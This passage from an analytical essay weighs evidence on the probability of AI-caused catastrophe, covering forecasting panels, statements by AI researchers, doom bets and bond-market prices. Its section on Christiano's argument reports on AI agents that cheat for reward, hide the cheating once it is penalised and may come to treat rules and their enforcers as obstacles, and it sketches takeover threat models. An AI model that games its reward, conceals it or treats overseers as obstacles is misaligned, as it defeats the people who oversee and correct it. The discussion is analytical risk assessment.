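AIRO's figures rise from 0.47% at the end of 2030 to 6% at the end of 2050, so the hazard is ln(0.9953 / 0.94) / 20, or 0.29% a year. The table applies the same formula to all the panels, and each panel's first period starts when it made its forecasts. The last column assumes that the hazard stays constant between 2031 and 2050 and gives the probability over roughly twenty years, which the surveys of researchers did not cover.

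| Source | Hazard per year to 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 | Total by end of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 0.6% |
| XPT experts | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.15% | 3.9% |
| LEAP experts | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% | 1.6% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 0.8% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% | 4.0% |
| AIRO | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% | 4.6% |

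In both LEAP's and AIRO's overall forecasts, the hazard is highest between 2031 and 2050, when the panel places much of its probability of AGI arriving, and lower afterwards. We would expect this pattern if most of the danger comes with the arrival of powerful AI. The hazard before 2030 is as high as in the following two decades only when the experts assume rapid progress.

Christiano's 15% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years implies an average hazard of 5.4% a year, about 80 times LEAP's figure and 50 times AIRO's. Some of the gap arises because the forecasts cover different outcomes. Christiano estimated in 2023 that most people would survive in half of AI takeovers, so counting only takeovers that kill most people would roughly halve the hazard, but it would still be 25 to 40 times the other two figures.

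The averages can hide a short peak. LEAP's average of 0.09% a year from 2031 to 2050 could mean a steady risk, or a risk of almost 0.9% a year in 2031 and 2032 and hardly any later. The panels asked about too few dates to distinguish these two patterns.

Reading a row of the table as one person's forecast can also mislead. Suppose one forecaster gives 0.1% for all three dates, another gives 0.1%, 10% and 10%, and a third gives 5% for all three. The medians are 0.1%, 5% and 5%, which suggests that the group puts nearly all of the risk between 2030 and 2050. Only the second forecaster does, with a probability of about 10% rather than 5%. The first sees almost no risk at any date, and the third puts all of it before 2030. The mean for 2030 is 1.7%, 17 times the median.

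*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts came from disagreement between people and half from each person's own uncertainty. A minority who expect catastrophe soon could therefore be quite large without affecting LEAP's medians for 2030.

Finally, all of these hazards are for mass death, so no row counts a bloodless takeover or a lasting tyranny. LEAP's experts think political harm is much more likely than mass death. If progress is rapid, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that two of the eight largest economies that are now democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Such a change would fall far short of permanent disempowerment, since countries can become democracies again, but the forecast illustrates why a figure of 0.3% or 2% for mass death is a poor guide to who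 will be in control.

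## Probabilities stated by researchers and company leaders

Medians from surveys and panels reveal little about the minority who expect catastrophe soon, but many of these people have given their own probabilities in interviews, lectures and social media posts. Such statements can draw attention to a new danger, but they can't show how common these views are, and several statements from people in the same circle may all rest on the same argument.

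### Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces most of his thread. He accused both companies of racing to superintelligence and said the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability of his own.

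Evan Hubinger replied less than an hour and a half later that the chance was above 10% within the next decade. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts that nine current and former staff of AI companies made over the next two days. Anna Wang of Anthropic called Coxon's view common among her peers, while Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was frightened by the pace but had no probability for literal extinction. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Geoffrey Hinton discussed the 10% figure on the BBC the next day, and Paul Christiano published his own estimates that week as he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

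### The figures and their conditions

| Speaker | Date | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | One year; three years | None | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | None | "High risk" |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | None given | Development as fast as possible | About 50% |
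| Christiano | November 2026 | Loss of control | One year | None | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | Every human dies | Ten years | None | Above 10% |
| Hinton | September 2026 | Every human dies | Ten years | None | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
| Hinton | October 2026 | Extinction | Coming decades | None | 10% to 20% |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | September 2026 | Extinction | None given | None | At least 10% |
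| Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research | August 2026 | Some form of AI takeover | 2040 | None given | Roughly 35% to 40% |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | None | 25% |

Christiano's November statements may differ little from his September figures, though they sound much more alarming. He didn't attach a number to "high risk", and he hoped the true probability was much lower than a coin flip. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes the remark about 10% and 1%. If the comparison is by ratio, the midpoint is about 3%, so the September estimate of 4% was already closer to 10% than to 1%. However, Christiano said the one-year risk would be significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead without precautions that slowed them down.

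*Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings* (Myle, 2026) describes the coin-flip estimate as a three-year risk. In the transcript from Christiano and Wiblin, however, the three-year period appears in the sentence that mentions "high risk", not with the coin-flip estimate, and Christiano adds that "much of the risk is further out".

Hinton's ten-year figure is less independent than it looks because it came from an interviewer's question. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that the BBC's Victoria Derbyshire asked him whether he would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity, perhaps in the next ten years, above 10%. The ten years and the 10% both match Hubinger's post from the day before. Hinton accepted them as reasonable without giving a new estimate. But he had given similar figures for years, starting with about 10% in 2023, according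 to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

His sense of how soon the danger will come has changed more. He told the BBC that he used to think it was 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer, according to Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026). A shorter timeline doesn't necessarily change the overall probability, because the same risk may just come sooner.

Amodei's 25% is the chance he gave of things going "really, really badly", not specifically of extinction. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports that he was answering a question about his P(doom), a term he said he hated, and that he gave a 75% chance of things going "really, really well". The two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no room for a mediocre future, so he was probably making a very rough split between good and bad outcomes. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* described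 the bad outcome as a "society-ending disaster", which is narrower than what he said.

Nanda gave his figure in a video for Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that he called it "ridiculously high". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in the same project, said only that the risk was "ramping up pretty fast". In an interview summarized by Reed (2026), Irving thought that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years and that companies' plans for aligning it might work, but that compelling evidence was missing. Greenblatt's estimate comes from the episode summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), which also reports that he expects superintelligence around 2032 or 2033.

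Of these people, only Christiano, Hubinger, Hinton and Greenblatt have made near-term predictions with a number and a date. Nanda's figure is not unusual, since about half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, either within a hundred years or with no deadline. Hubinger's estimate is unusual because of its deadline.

Hubinger clarified after his post that the risk from present models is low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. Nikola Jurkovic, who takes a similar position, gives about even odds of catastrophe by the end of 2030 if nobody slows AI development, but also co-wrote the METR review that agreed the risk was low as of July 2026. Both views depend on how quickly AI will change.

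### Christiano's argument

Christiano has explained his reasoning in more detail than the others, starting with the pace of progress. In his lectures, he cited a Center for AI Safety test of tasks that take freelancers about ten hours. Infobae reports that AI completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now completes about 40%. Christiano also said that AI made greater advances in mathematics in October than in the previous decade.

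He then asks what would happen if machine learning research had a month like that. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) describes his view that machine learning is a lot like mathematics, though it is messier, depends more on scarce computing power, and attracts far more investment. Once AI can do all the research, each improvement gives companies more and better automated researchers. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimates that six months of this could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was invented. He expects that to produce superintelligence.

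Companies train agents to earn as much reward as possible, and an agent can often get more by cheating. When developers penalize cheating, some agents learn to hide it. Paul Christiano thinks this could escalate, with AI coming to see rules and the people who enforce them as obstacles, according to a summary by Fakti.bg (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He sees the Hugging Face attack as evidence that this danger is more than theoretical. According to Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, the agents in that attack did not see humans as obstacles or have the ambition to take over completely, as agents in a takeover attempt would.

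Zvi, who mostly agrees with Christiano, lists several ways an AI attack might stop short of a takeover. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, it might decide that going further was too risky, or people might notice in time. Christiano answers that companies may be unable to respond well even if they notice. Their security is too weak to stop a capable government from stealing a dangerous model, so pausing could leave them racing against a less careful rival.

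### Which step carries the short deadline

The arguments about training and weak responses, if right, would apply whether superintelligence arrived in 2029 or 2059. Zvi remarks that, apart from the timing, Christiano could have described nearly the same world in 2016. Fortune (2023) already quoted Christiano giving roughly even odds of doom shortly after human-level AI. Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gives his timelines that year as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

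On the podcast in November 2026, he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow. Combining that with his coin flip gives

1/3 × 1/2 ≈ 17%

for a takeover within roughly a year at full speed, assuming that it follows quickly. This fits his remark that the risk would then be significantly above 10%. Someone who halves the conditional risk still gets 8%, but someone who keeps the coin flip and gives superintelligence a 3% chance of arriving within the year gets 1.5%. The short deadline therefore comes almost entirely from the claim that automated research will soon produce superintelligence.

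Christiano is unsure about that claim. In September he said that full automation of AI research could easily take anywhere from several months to several years. If it takes several years, a takeover by late 2029 through this route is very unlikely, even if he is right about everything else. By November he had raised his estimate of the chance of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds, based partly on METR's findings at Anthropic, but he said he had low confidence in the data.

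His comparison with mathematics is suggestive, though a computer can't check whether a research idea is promising the way it can check a proof. OpenAI's much better research agents have also not yet greatly accelerated progress in its models, which is another reason for caution. The argument gives reason to treat a takeover within three years as possible and worth preparing for, but it doesn't establish how likely the acceleration it depends on is.

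### The skeptics' reasons

Axios reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" and that any estimate is a wild guess. Readers can get an upper limit from his comparison only if they already have a probability for nuclear war. The same article gives the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99.99%. If LeCun is right that any estimate is a wild guess, near-certainty of doom is as hard to justify as complete dismissal.

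Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said Hinton's figure was based on neither science nor research, and that it wasn't scientific just because a scientist had said it. Hinton replied that he wasn't predicting anything and wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. Huang is right that the figure has no scientific basis, but the risk could still be large even though there is no scientific method for estimating it.

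In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) challenges the step that matters most for Christiano's deadline, which is AI improving itself without people. He accepts that AI can improve parts of the machinery it learns with. For example, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train its underlying model. But he argues that this is very different from a process that keeps going without people. He compares the problem to building a living cell, where biologists can make many of the components but can't get them to sustain one another. He also doubts that training toward a fixed objective can lead to new scientific concepts, since nobody could have written down the objective for discovering calculus.

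This is a serious objection to the idea of an unlimited intelligence explosion, but Christiano's argument may not require an unlimited one. A company that already knows how to train AI could speed up greatly by automating its existing kind of research, even if AI never invented anything like calculus. No one knows how far that could go before new concepts became necessary. Some of Klainerman's doubts also rest on the philosophical view, which many AI researchers would reject, that the mind can discover a reality beyond the physical world.

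Other optimists, according to the L.A. Times, point out that societies usually fix problems as they emerge, as with the Y2K computer bug, and that even very strong AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world. Hinton disputes the second point, and told the BBC that an AI could cause complete chaos just by talking to people. Past success at fixing problems is good evidence about dangers that leave time for repairs, but Christiano argues that AI might not leave that time.

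### How much insider testimony is worth

Company researchers work with models that nobody outside can use, and outsiders can later check some of what they say. In his September posts, Hubinger wrote that AI was speeding up its own development faster than Anthropic had expected. METR's assessment of the company's progress in October later supported this. Insiders seem to know things about the pace of AI research that outsiders learn later or not at all.

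Insiders have much less of an advantage in estimating the risk of catastrophe once superintelligence exists. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so insiders rely on the same arguments as everyone else, along with their experience of how current models misbehave. A forecaster could reasonably give insiders' estimates more weight on arrival dates than on what happens afterwards.

The number of people speaking out is weak evidence of how common their view is, because they chose to speak. If 5,000 people worked at the leading companies and only 4% of them put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, that would still be 200 people, enough for many articles like Zeteo's. Wang's remark that the sentiment is common among her peers is more informative than a count of posts, but people's peers often share their views.

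The speakers also influence one another. Hubinger was replying to Coxon, Wolfe to Hubinger, and Hinton to a question that repeated Hubinger's numbers. Hinton introduced Christiano at the Toronto lectures, and Myle writes that Hinton was reportedly preparing to warn government leaders in Dublin of a meaningful risk within about three years. If n people's errors are equally large and any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

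n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth fewer than two. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI forecasts, but people who read the same arguments and work at the same few companies probably share many of the same errors.

Commenters on Christiano's statement remember him as a counterweight to Yudkowsky's pessimism within the AI safety community, and Chivers also presents Christiano's warning as notable given his past views. Those views make his warning more informative than a new one from someone who has always expected doom. But he mainly changed his view of the timing, so his shift adds little evidence that superintelligence would be dangerous.

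Some of the people giving these warnings may also benefit from them. Hubinger's post came weeks before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, which could value the company at $2 trillion, and some people called the post fear marketing. Warnings might also lead to regulation that keeps out new competitors. According to Infobae, Gizmodo noted that some safety organizations raise money and benefit from urgency, but considered it cynical to explain the warnings by that alone.

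Researchers and executives also face pressure to understate the risk. Coxon said executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than they do to the press. Staff in the Palisade videos said AI companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Christiano has no OpenAI equity, but one commenter thought he had softened his statement because he was becoming a director. Another argued that joining would keep him from discussing AI companies honestly.

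Drake Thomas of Anthropic answered the marketing charge by writing that he would give up his equity for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Coxon said people at Anthropic build something they fear because they believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they have to get there first. These replies make it plausible that most of the speakers are sincere, but they could still be wrong, especially about an event with no precedent.

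Christiano and Hinton have both acknowledged how hard it is to estimate the risk. Christiano called his 4% and 15% a way of "communicating roughly how big I think the problem is", and said he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates. Hinton has said that nobody knows how to give a sensible estimate, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1%. Hinton's two claims are consistent only if giving a 1% estimate requires more knowledge than giving a 10% estimate. That is somewhat plausible, because confidently dismissing a new danger takes evidence, but the same reasoning could justify a 10% estimate for almost any danger that nobody understands.

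Hinton compares AI to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. He doesn't think the exact figure matters, because 8% or 15% would lead to the same decision. But people do get into cars knowing there is a small chance of a fatal crash, so his argument still depends on the risk being much closer to 10% than to the 0.01% that superforecasters gave for an AI catastrophe by 2030.

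## Bets, market prices and the record of earlier forecasts

People can state a probability of catastrophe without risking money, but those who bet or invest according to it may lose some. Bets and market prices might therefore provide an outside check on stated probabilities, and earlier forecasts whose dates have passed provide another.

### Paying the pessimist first

A pessimist who won an ordinary bet on human extinction couldn't collect, because nobody would be left to pay or spend the money. Even someone certain of doom therefore has no financial reason to take the bet. *Betting on bad futures*, a post on LessWrong, describes a solution from the economist Garett Jones. The optimist pays at the start, and the pessimist repays a larger sum if the world survives.

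Bryan Caplan, also an economist, made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017 (Caplan 2017). Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before January 1, 2030. Caplan would win even after an AI takeover if any biological humans were still living on the surface of the Earth.

Suppose Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow or invest at a real interest rate r, meaning a rate after inflation. By 2030 the $100 is worth 100 × (1 + r)^13, and the expected repayment is 200 × (1 − p), where p is his probability of doom. The bet breaks even when these are equal, which gives

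p = 1 − (1 + r)^13 / 2.

He expects to gain on average if his probability is higher than this, and Caplan expects to gain if his own is lower. In 2026 Caplan made a second bet with Greg Colbourn, who argues for planning by the 10% date. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid $250 in return for an inflation-adjusted $500 on the same date in 2030. The table shows the break-even probabilities for both bets.

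| Real interest rate available elsewhere | 2017 bet (13 years) | 2026 bet (about 4 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 4% | 17% | 42% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |

Doubling money in 13 years takes a real return of about 5.5% a year. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at that rate should accept Caplan's $100 even if they are certain the world will survive. Caplan said the first bet was primarily about whether real interest rates stay below 5.5%. Another economist, Scott Sumner, asked in the comments how it differed from any other loan.

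The risk of default makes the terms even harder to interpret. If Caplan saw a 10% chance that Yudkowsky would not repay him in a surviving world, his break-even probability at a 2% interest rate would drop from 35% to 28%. One commenter suspected that the risk of default was related to Yudkowsky's beliefs, and a person who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment.

Yudkowsky also said that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and he was half-jokingly trying to use Caplan's winning record to save the world. With $100 at stake, he may have made the bet more for the joke than for the money.

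The second bet is more informative because interest matters much less over four years. Colbourn is in effect borrowing at about 19% a year above inflation, which is a poor deal for anyone who can borrow more cheaply and thinks extinction by 2030 is unlikely. But $250 is a small price for publicity, so the bet is better evidence of Colbourn's sincerity than of his probability being above 40%.

Caplan argues that people who really expected doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and he says he has never met anyone who claims to be doing this. This is a fair challenge to someone who is nearly certain of extinction within a few years. It is much weaker against someone with Hubinger's estimate of a little over 10% within a decade. That person still has almost a 90% chance of having to repay, and the chance of escaping the debt is worth only about one percentage point of interest a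 year. Many people with such estimates also hope to prevent the catastrophe, and bankruptcy would hinder their efforts.

Other bets test one claim in a doom forecast separately from the rest. A commenter on Caplan's post had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive an inflation-adjusted $1,000 if someone creates superintelligence that doesn't share human goals and the world survives. Leaving interest aside, the bet favors Yudkowsky if the chance of both happening is below 1%. Someone who thinks such an AI has a 50% chance of ever existing would therefore have to put the chance of surviving it below 2% to take his side. The bet is about what happens after such an AI is created, and it sets no deadline for creating one.

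Caplan also has a $5,000 bet with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Caplan describes it in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* as a bet on whether AI will dramatically change the world economy, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Karnofsky would win if, for example, the world's real output quadrupled. People can settle this bet while they are still alive, but the result will mostly be evidence about AI's economic effects.

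### Why doom should raise interest rates

Investors make much larger bets on the future when they buy long-term government bonds. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich. People who expect to die soon, or to be far richer next year, have little reason to save. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to pay higher interest.

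The standard formula for this is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how much people prefer money now to money later, including their risk of dying, g is the growth rate, and σ measures how much they want to keep their spending steady over time. In an earlier blog post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1% and σ at 1. An increase in growth from 2% to 30% a year then raises the real interest rate from 3% to 31%.

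If extinction within ten years has a probability p, that risk alone lowers the price of a bond that repays its owner in ten years by a fraction p and raises its annual yield by −ln(1 − p)/10. A 10% chance of extinction adds 1.1 percentage points to the yield, and a 50% chance adds 6.9. The experts on the LEAP panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe over the next ten years at a little under 1%. Even if every such catastrophe made savings worthless, that would add less than 0.1 points, which is too little to detect in the bond market.

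Most people who expect powerful AI soon also think it might go well, and that prospect raises the yield too. Suppose an investor sees a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and a 25% chance that people will be able to spend ten times as much as they otherwise would. With σ at 1, a dollar in the rich future is worth a tenth as much to its owner, so the bond loses 32.5% of its value and the yield rises by 3.9 points. Bond prices therefore test this combination of beliefs more severely than a belief in doom alone.

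Yields have risen only modestly. The US ten-year real interest rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022. In October 2026 it was 2.75%, after a peak of 2.98% early in the month, according to El Financiero's *La factura anticipada* (2026). In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin said the thirty-year rate was at its highest in 20 to 25 years but still within historical norms. He thinks market prices are inconsistent with a confident expectation of 30% growth soon, though he considers such growth quite possible in the longer run. An increase in growth to 5% would be hard to detect in interest rates.

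The increase since 2022 has many better explanations than fear of extinction. If that fear accounted for all of it, the increase would correspond to about an 11% chance of extinction over ten years. Robertson (2026) reports in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* that AI companies and governments were both selling more bonds as real borrowing costs reached their highest in over a decade. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), analysts at the bank ING attributed only about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth, and gave inflation and government deficits as the main causes.

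Interest rates across maturities don't look like a bet on transformative AI either. El Financiero reports a model by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde in which news of a coming wave of automation leaves short-term rates unchanged but raises the ten-year real rate by 4 to 8.5 percentage points and the thirty-year rate by 14 to 28. Between March and October, the actual two-year rate rose by 1.57 points, the ten-year by 0.74 and the thirty-year by 0.42. Fernández-Villaverde concludes that anyone who believes in transformative AI disagrees with the bond market.

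Investors disagree about whether AI is raising bond yields, even when AI's prospects worsen. The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) describes a week in which technology shares fell 5.5% and ten-year yields also fell, as one would expect if spending on AI had been pushing yields up. According to Collection Industry News' *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*, the economist Robin Brooks studied a sell-off of AI shares after the November midterm elections and found that the yield investors expected on ten-year bonds ten years ahead had not fallen. He blamed government debt, rather than AI spending, for the year's rise in yields.

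### Objections to reading doom from interest rates

A high interest rate could mean that investors expect prosperity, extinction or neither, so it can't confirm a doom forecast. A low rate is more useful because expecting either prosperity or extinction should raise it, but the rate could stay low for several reasons even if investors were worried.

The prospect of extinction raises interest rates, but Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the prospect of a disaster with survivors may lower them, because people save more to protect themselves. Fear of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the event that LEAP and AIRO forecast, could therefore lower rates. An investor who fears both extinction and a catastrophe with survivors might pay about the same for a bond as one who fears neither.

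Inequality could also dampen the effect of growth on interest rates, if most investors expect a small group to receive the gains. Chow and colleagues reply that prices depend most on the views of wealthy people, who would then want to save less. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects more generally that the effect may depend on the kind of growth.

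The best evidence on whether people save less when they expect to die sooner comes from individuals. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi increased life expectancy, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people had a specific medical reason to expect a shorter life, and an investor who has read a forecast about AI may react much less. Chow and colleagues found essentially no research that measures how interest rates respond to extinction risk.

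Finally, the market could be wrong. Chow and colleagues estimated that if it was, investors who saw the mistake could make about $1 trillion from US government bonds alone. In an efficient market, people would make that trade until the mistake disappeared. However, traders who expect extinction can profit from falling bond prices only if other investors become worried first, with enough time left to spend the money. They would gain nothing if the danger came suddenly. Traders therefore have less incentive to correct the market when they expect extinction than when they expect prosperity.

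Low real interest rates are still decent evidence that investors in general don't expect AI to transform the economy within a decade. They are poor evidence against a 5% or 10% chance of extinction, because ordinary changes in rates can easily hide an effect of that size. The ten-year real rate was below −1% in March 2022, for example, and by December it had risen by more than 2.6 points for reasons that had nothing to do with AI.

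### Bond yields around new AI models

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) measures how yields changed when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released major models, using 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if each release had made extreme outcomes seem closer.

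To check whether this was chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation with 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years. After they corrected for testing many bonds, the result was significant for a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release (p = 0.039), but not for 30 days (p = 0.132). The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner, with no significant change around the 13 after which they expected it later.

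In a simple model, the average release corresponds to a drop of about 0.05 percentage points in expected annual consumption growth, or about 0.1 points in the annual probability of either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered "No". Andrews and Farboodi have since concluded that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection to it.

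The changes in probability that the model implies are implausibly large when added together. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, calculates that in the study's first version, releases in 2023 and 2024 implied a total drop of three percentage points in the annual probability of doom or abundance. That probability must therefore have started at 3% or higher, which means at least a 26% chance over a decade. It is hard to believe that investors thought the chance was so high before 2023, when long-term real rates had recently been below zero.

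Some explanations don't involve extinction. Good news about AI may shift wealth to rich households that save a lot, which increases demand for safe bonds. It may also improve the government's expected finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi tested the extinction explanation directly by comparing ordinary bonds with inflation-protected bonds that pay out on the same date. Extinction would make both worthless, so a change in its probability should change both prices by the same proportion. The ratio of the two prices changed around the releases, so a change in the probability of extreme outcomes can't be the only cause.

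Björkegren then added open models, which anyone can download and modify, for a total of 47 releases. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the 24 closed models but rose by about as much around the 23 open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Forecasts of when general AI would arrive shifted similarly around both kinds, so investors were probably not reacting mainly to how close powerful AI had come. They may have been reacting to who would profit from it, or the dates may have coincided with other news. In either case, no one can derive a probability of doom from these yield changes.

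### Metaculus and the missing payout

Metaculus combines the predictions of many volunteers, who earn points for accuracy. Its forecasts of arrival dates can be scored as usual, because people can check whether they were right. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that Metaculus's median date for transformative AI was 2032 in April 2026, compared with the 2057 implied by LEAP's experts that spring, though the definitions differ.

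Metaculus also asks about human extinction, and there the points create the same problem as an ordinary bet. Suppose a forecaster believes that extinction has a probability p but enters a probability q, and that the site uses a logarithmic score. If humanity survives, the forecaster receives ln(1 − q). If it doesn't, nobody receives anything. The expected score is

(1 − p) × ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. Someone with a 1% probability of doom and someone with a 60% probability would both earn the most points by entering the lowest number allowed. Many volunteers probably answer honestly anyway, but the scoring gives them no reason to, and a low community forecast could reflect either belief or points.

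A prediction market wouldn't solve this. A contract that pays $1 if humanity goes extinct is worthless to every buyer, and one that pays $1 if humanity survives is a bond, so its price depends on interest rates as well as the chance of survival. Forecasting sites can ask about smaller disasters instead, or use reciprocal scoring as the XPT did, but then they reward people for predicting other events or other people's forecasts.

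### The record on capabilities

Predictions that AI would soon surpass people are older than the current technology. Klainerman traces the extinction warnings to a 1983 essay by the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who thought humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own. In 1993 Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

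No AI had surpassed people in general ability when the thirty years ended in 2023, so Vinge's main prediction failed. The upper end of his range, 2030, has not passed, and several forecasters now expect powerful AI by then. Even if it arrives by 2030, that would not confirm his view of what happens next.

Surveys show that people also disagreed before the current boom. In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists (quoted in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). About half of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs considered it "negligible", and most of the rest considered it "substantial". At a conference in 2006, 41% of participants thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41%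 thought they never would.

In a survey in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. Of the 549 people invited, 170 replied.

An event with a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times out of ten, so the forecast didn't fail just because 2022 passed without such machines. Someone who had given a 1% chance did only slightly better, since they had rated that outcome just 1.1 times as likely. The median date of 2040 can't be scored yet. It is earlier than the dates that AI Impacts' respondents gave from 2016 to 2024, but it is for an easier milestone.

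Müller and Bostrom warned that predictions of advanced AI tend to cluster about 25 years ahead, no matter when people make them. If that were still happening, the predicted date would get a year later every year. In AI Impacts' surveys, it has moved earlier instead. Researchers in 2016 expected machines to outperform people at every task in 45 years, and in 2024 they expected it in 18. They may have overreacted to recent progress.

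Müller and Bostrom also asked about the long-term effects of such machines, and respondents gave an average 18% chance of an existential catastrophe. That is close to the mean in AI Impacts' survey twelve years later, though the questions differ. Attendees of conferences on general AI gave 24%, compared with 8% among the most cited AI researchers and 6% among members of a Greek AI association. Forecasts of when the machines will arrive have since changed by decades, but average estimates of the danger have hardly changed and still depend heavily on who answers.

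Forecasts made in the last few years have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In 2016, before his bet with Caplan, Yudkowsky bet that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. He took the same side as a group of superforecasters and lost. The XPT forecasters made a similar mistake in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

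In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters and the public had the largest errors, and AI experts also guessed too low, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Superforecasters had predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they reached $100 billion in July. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but he predicted that AI models would score only 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They scored 94% by September.

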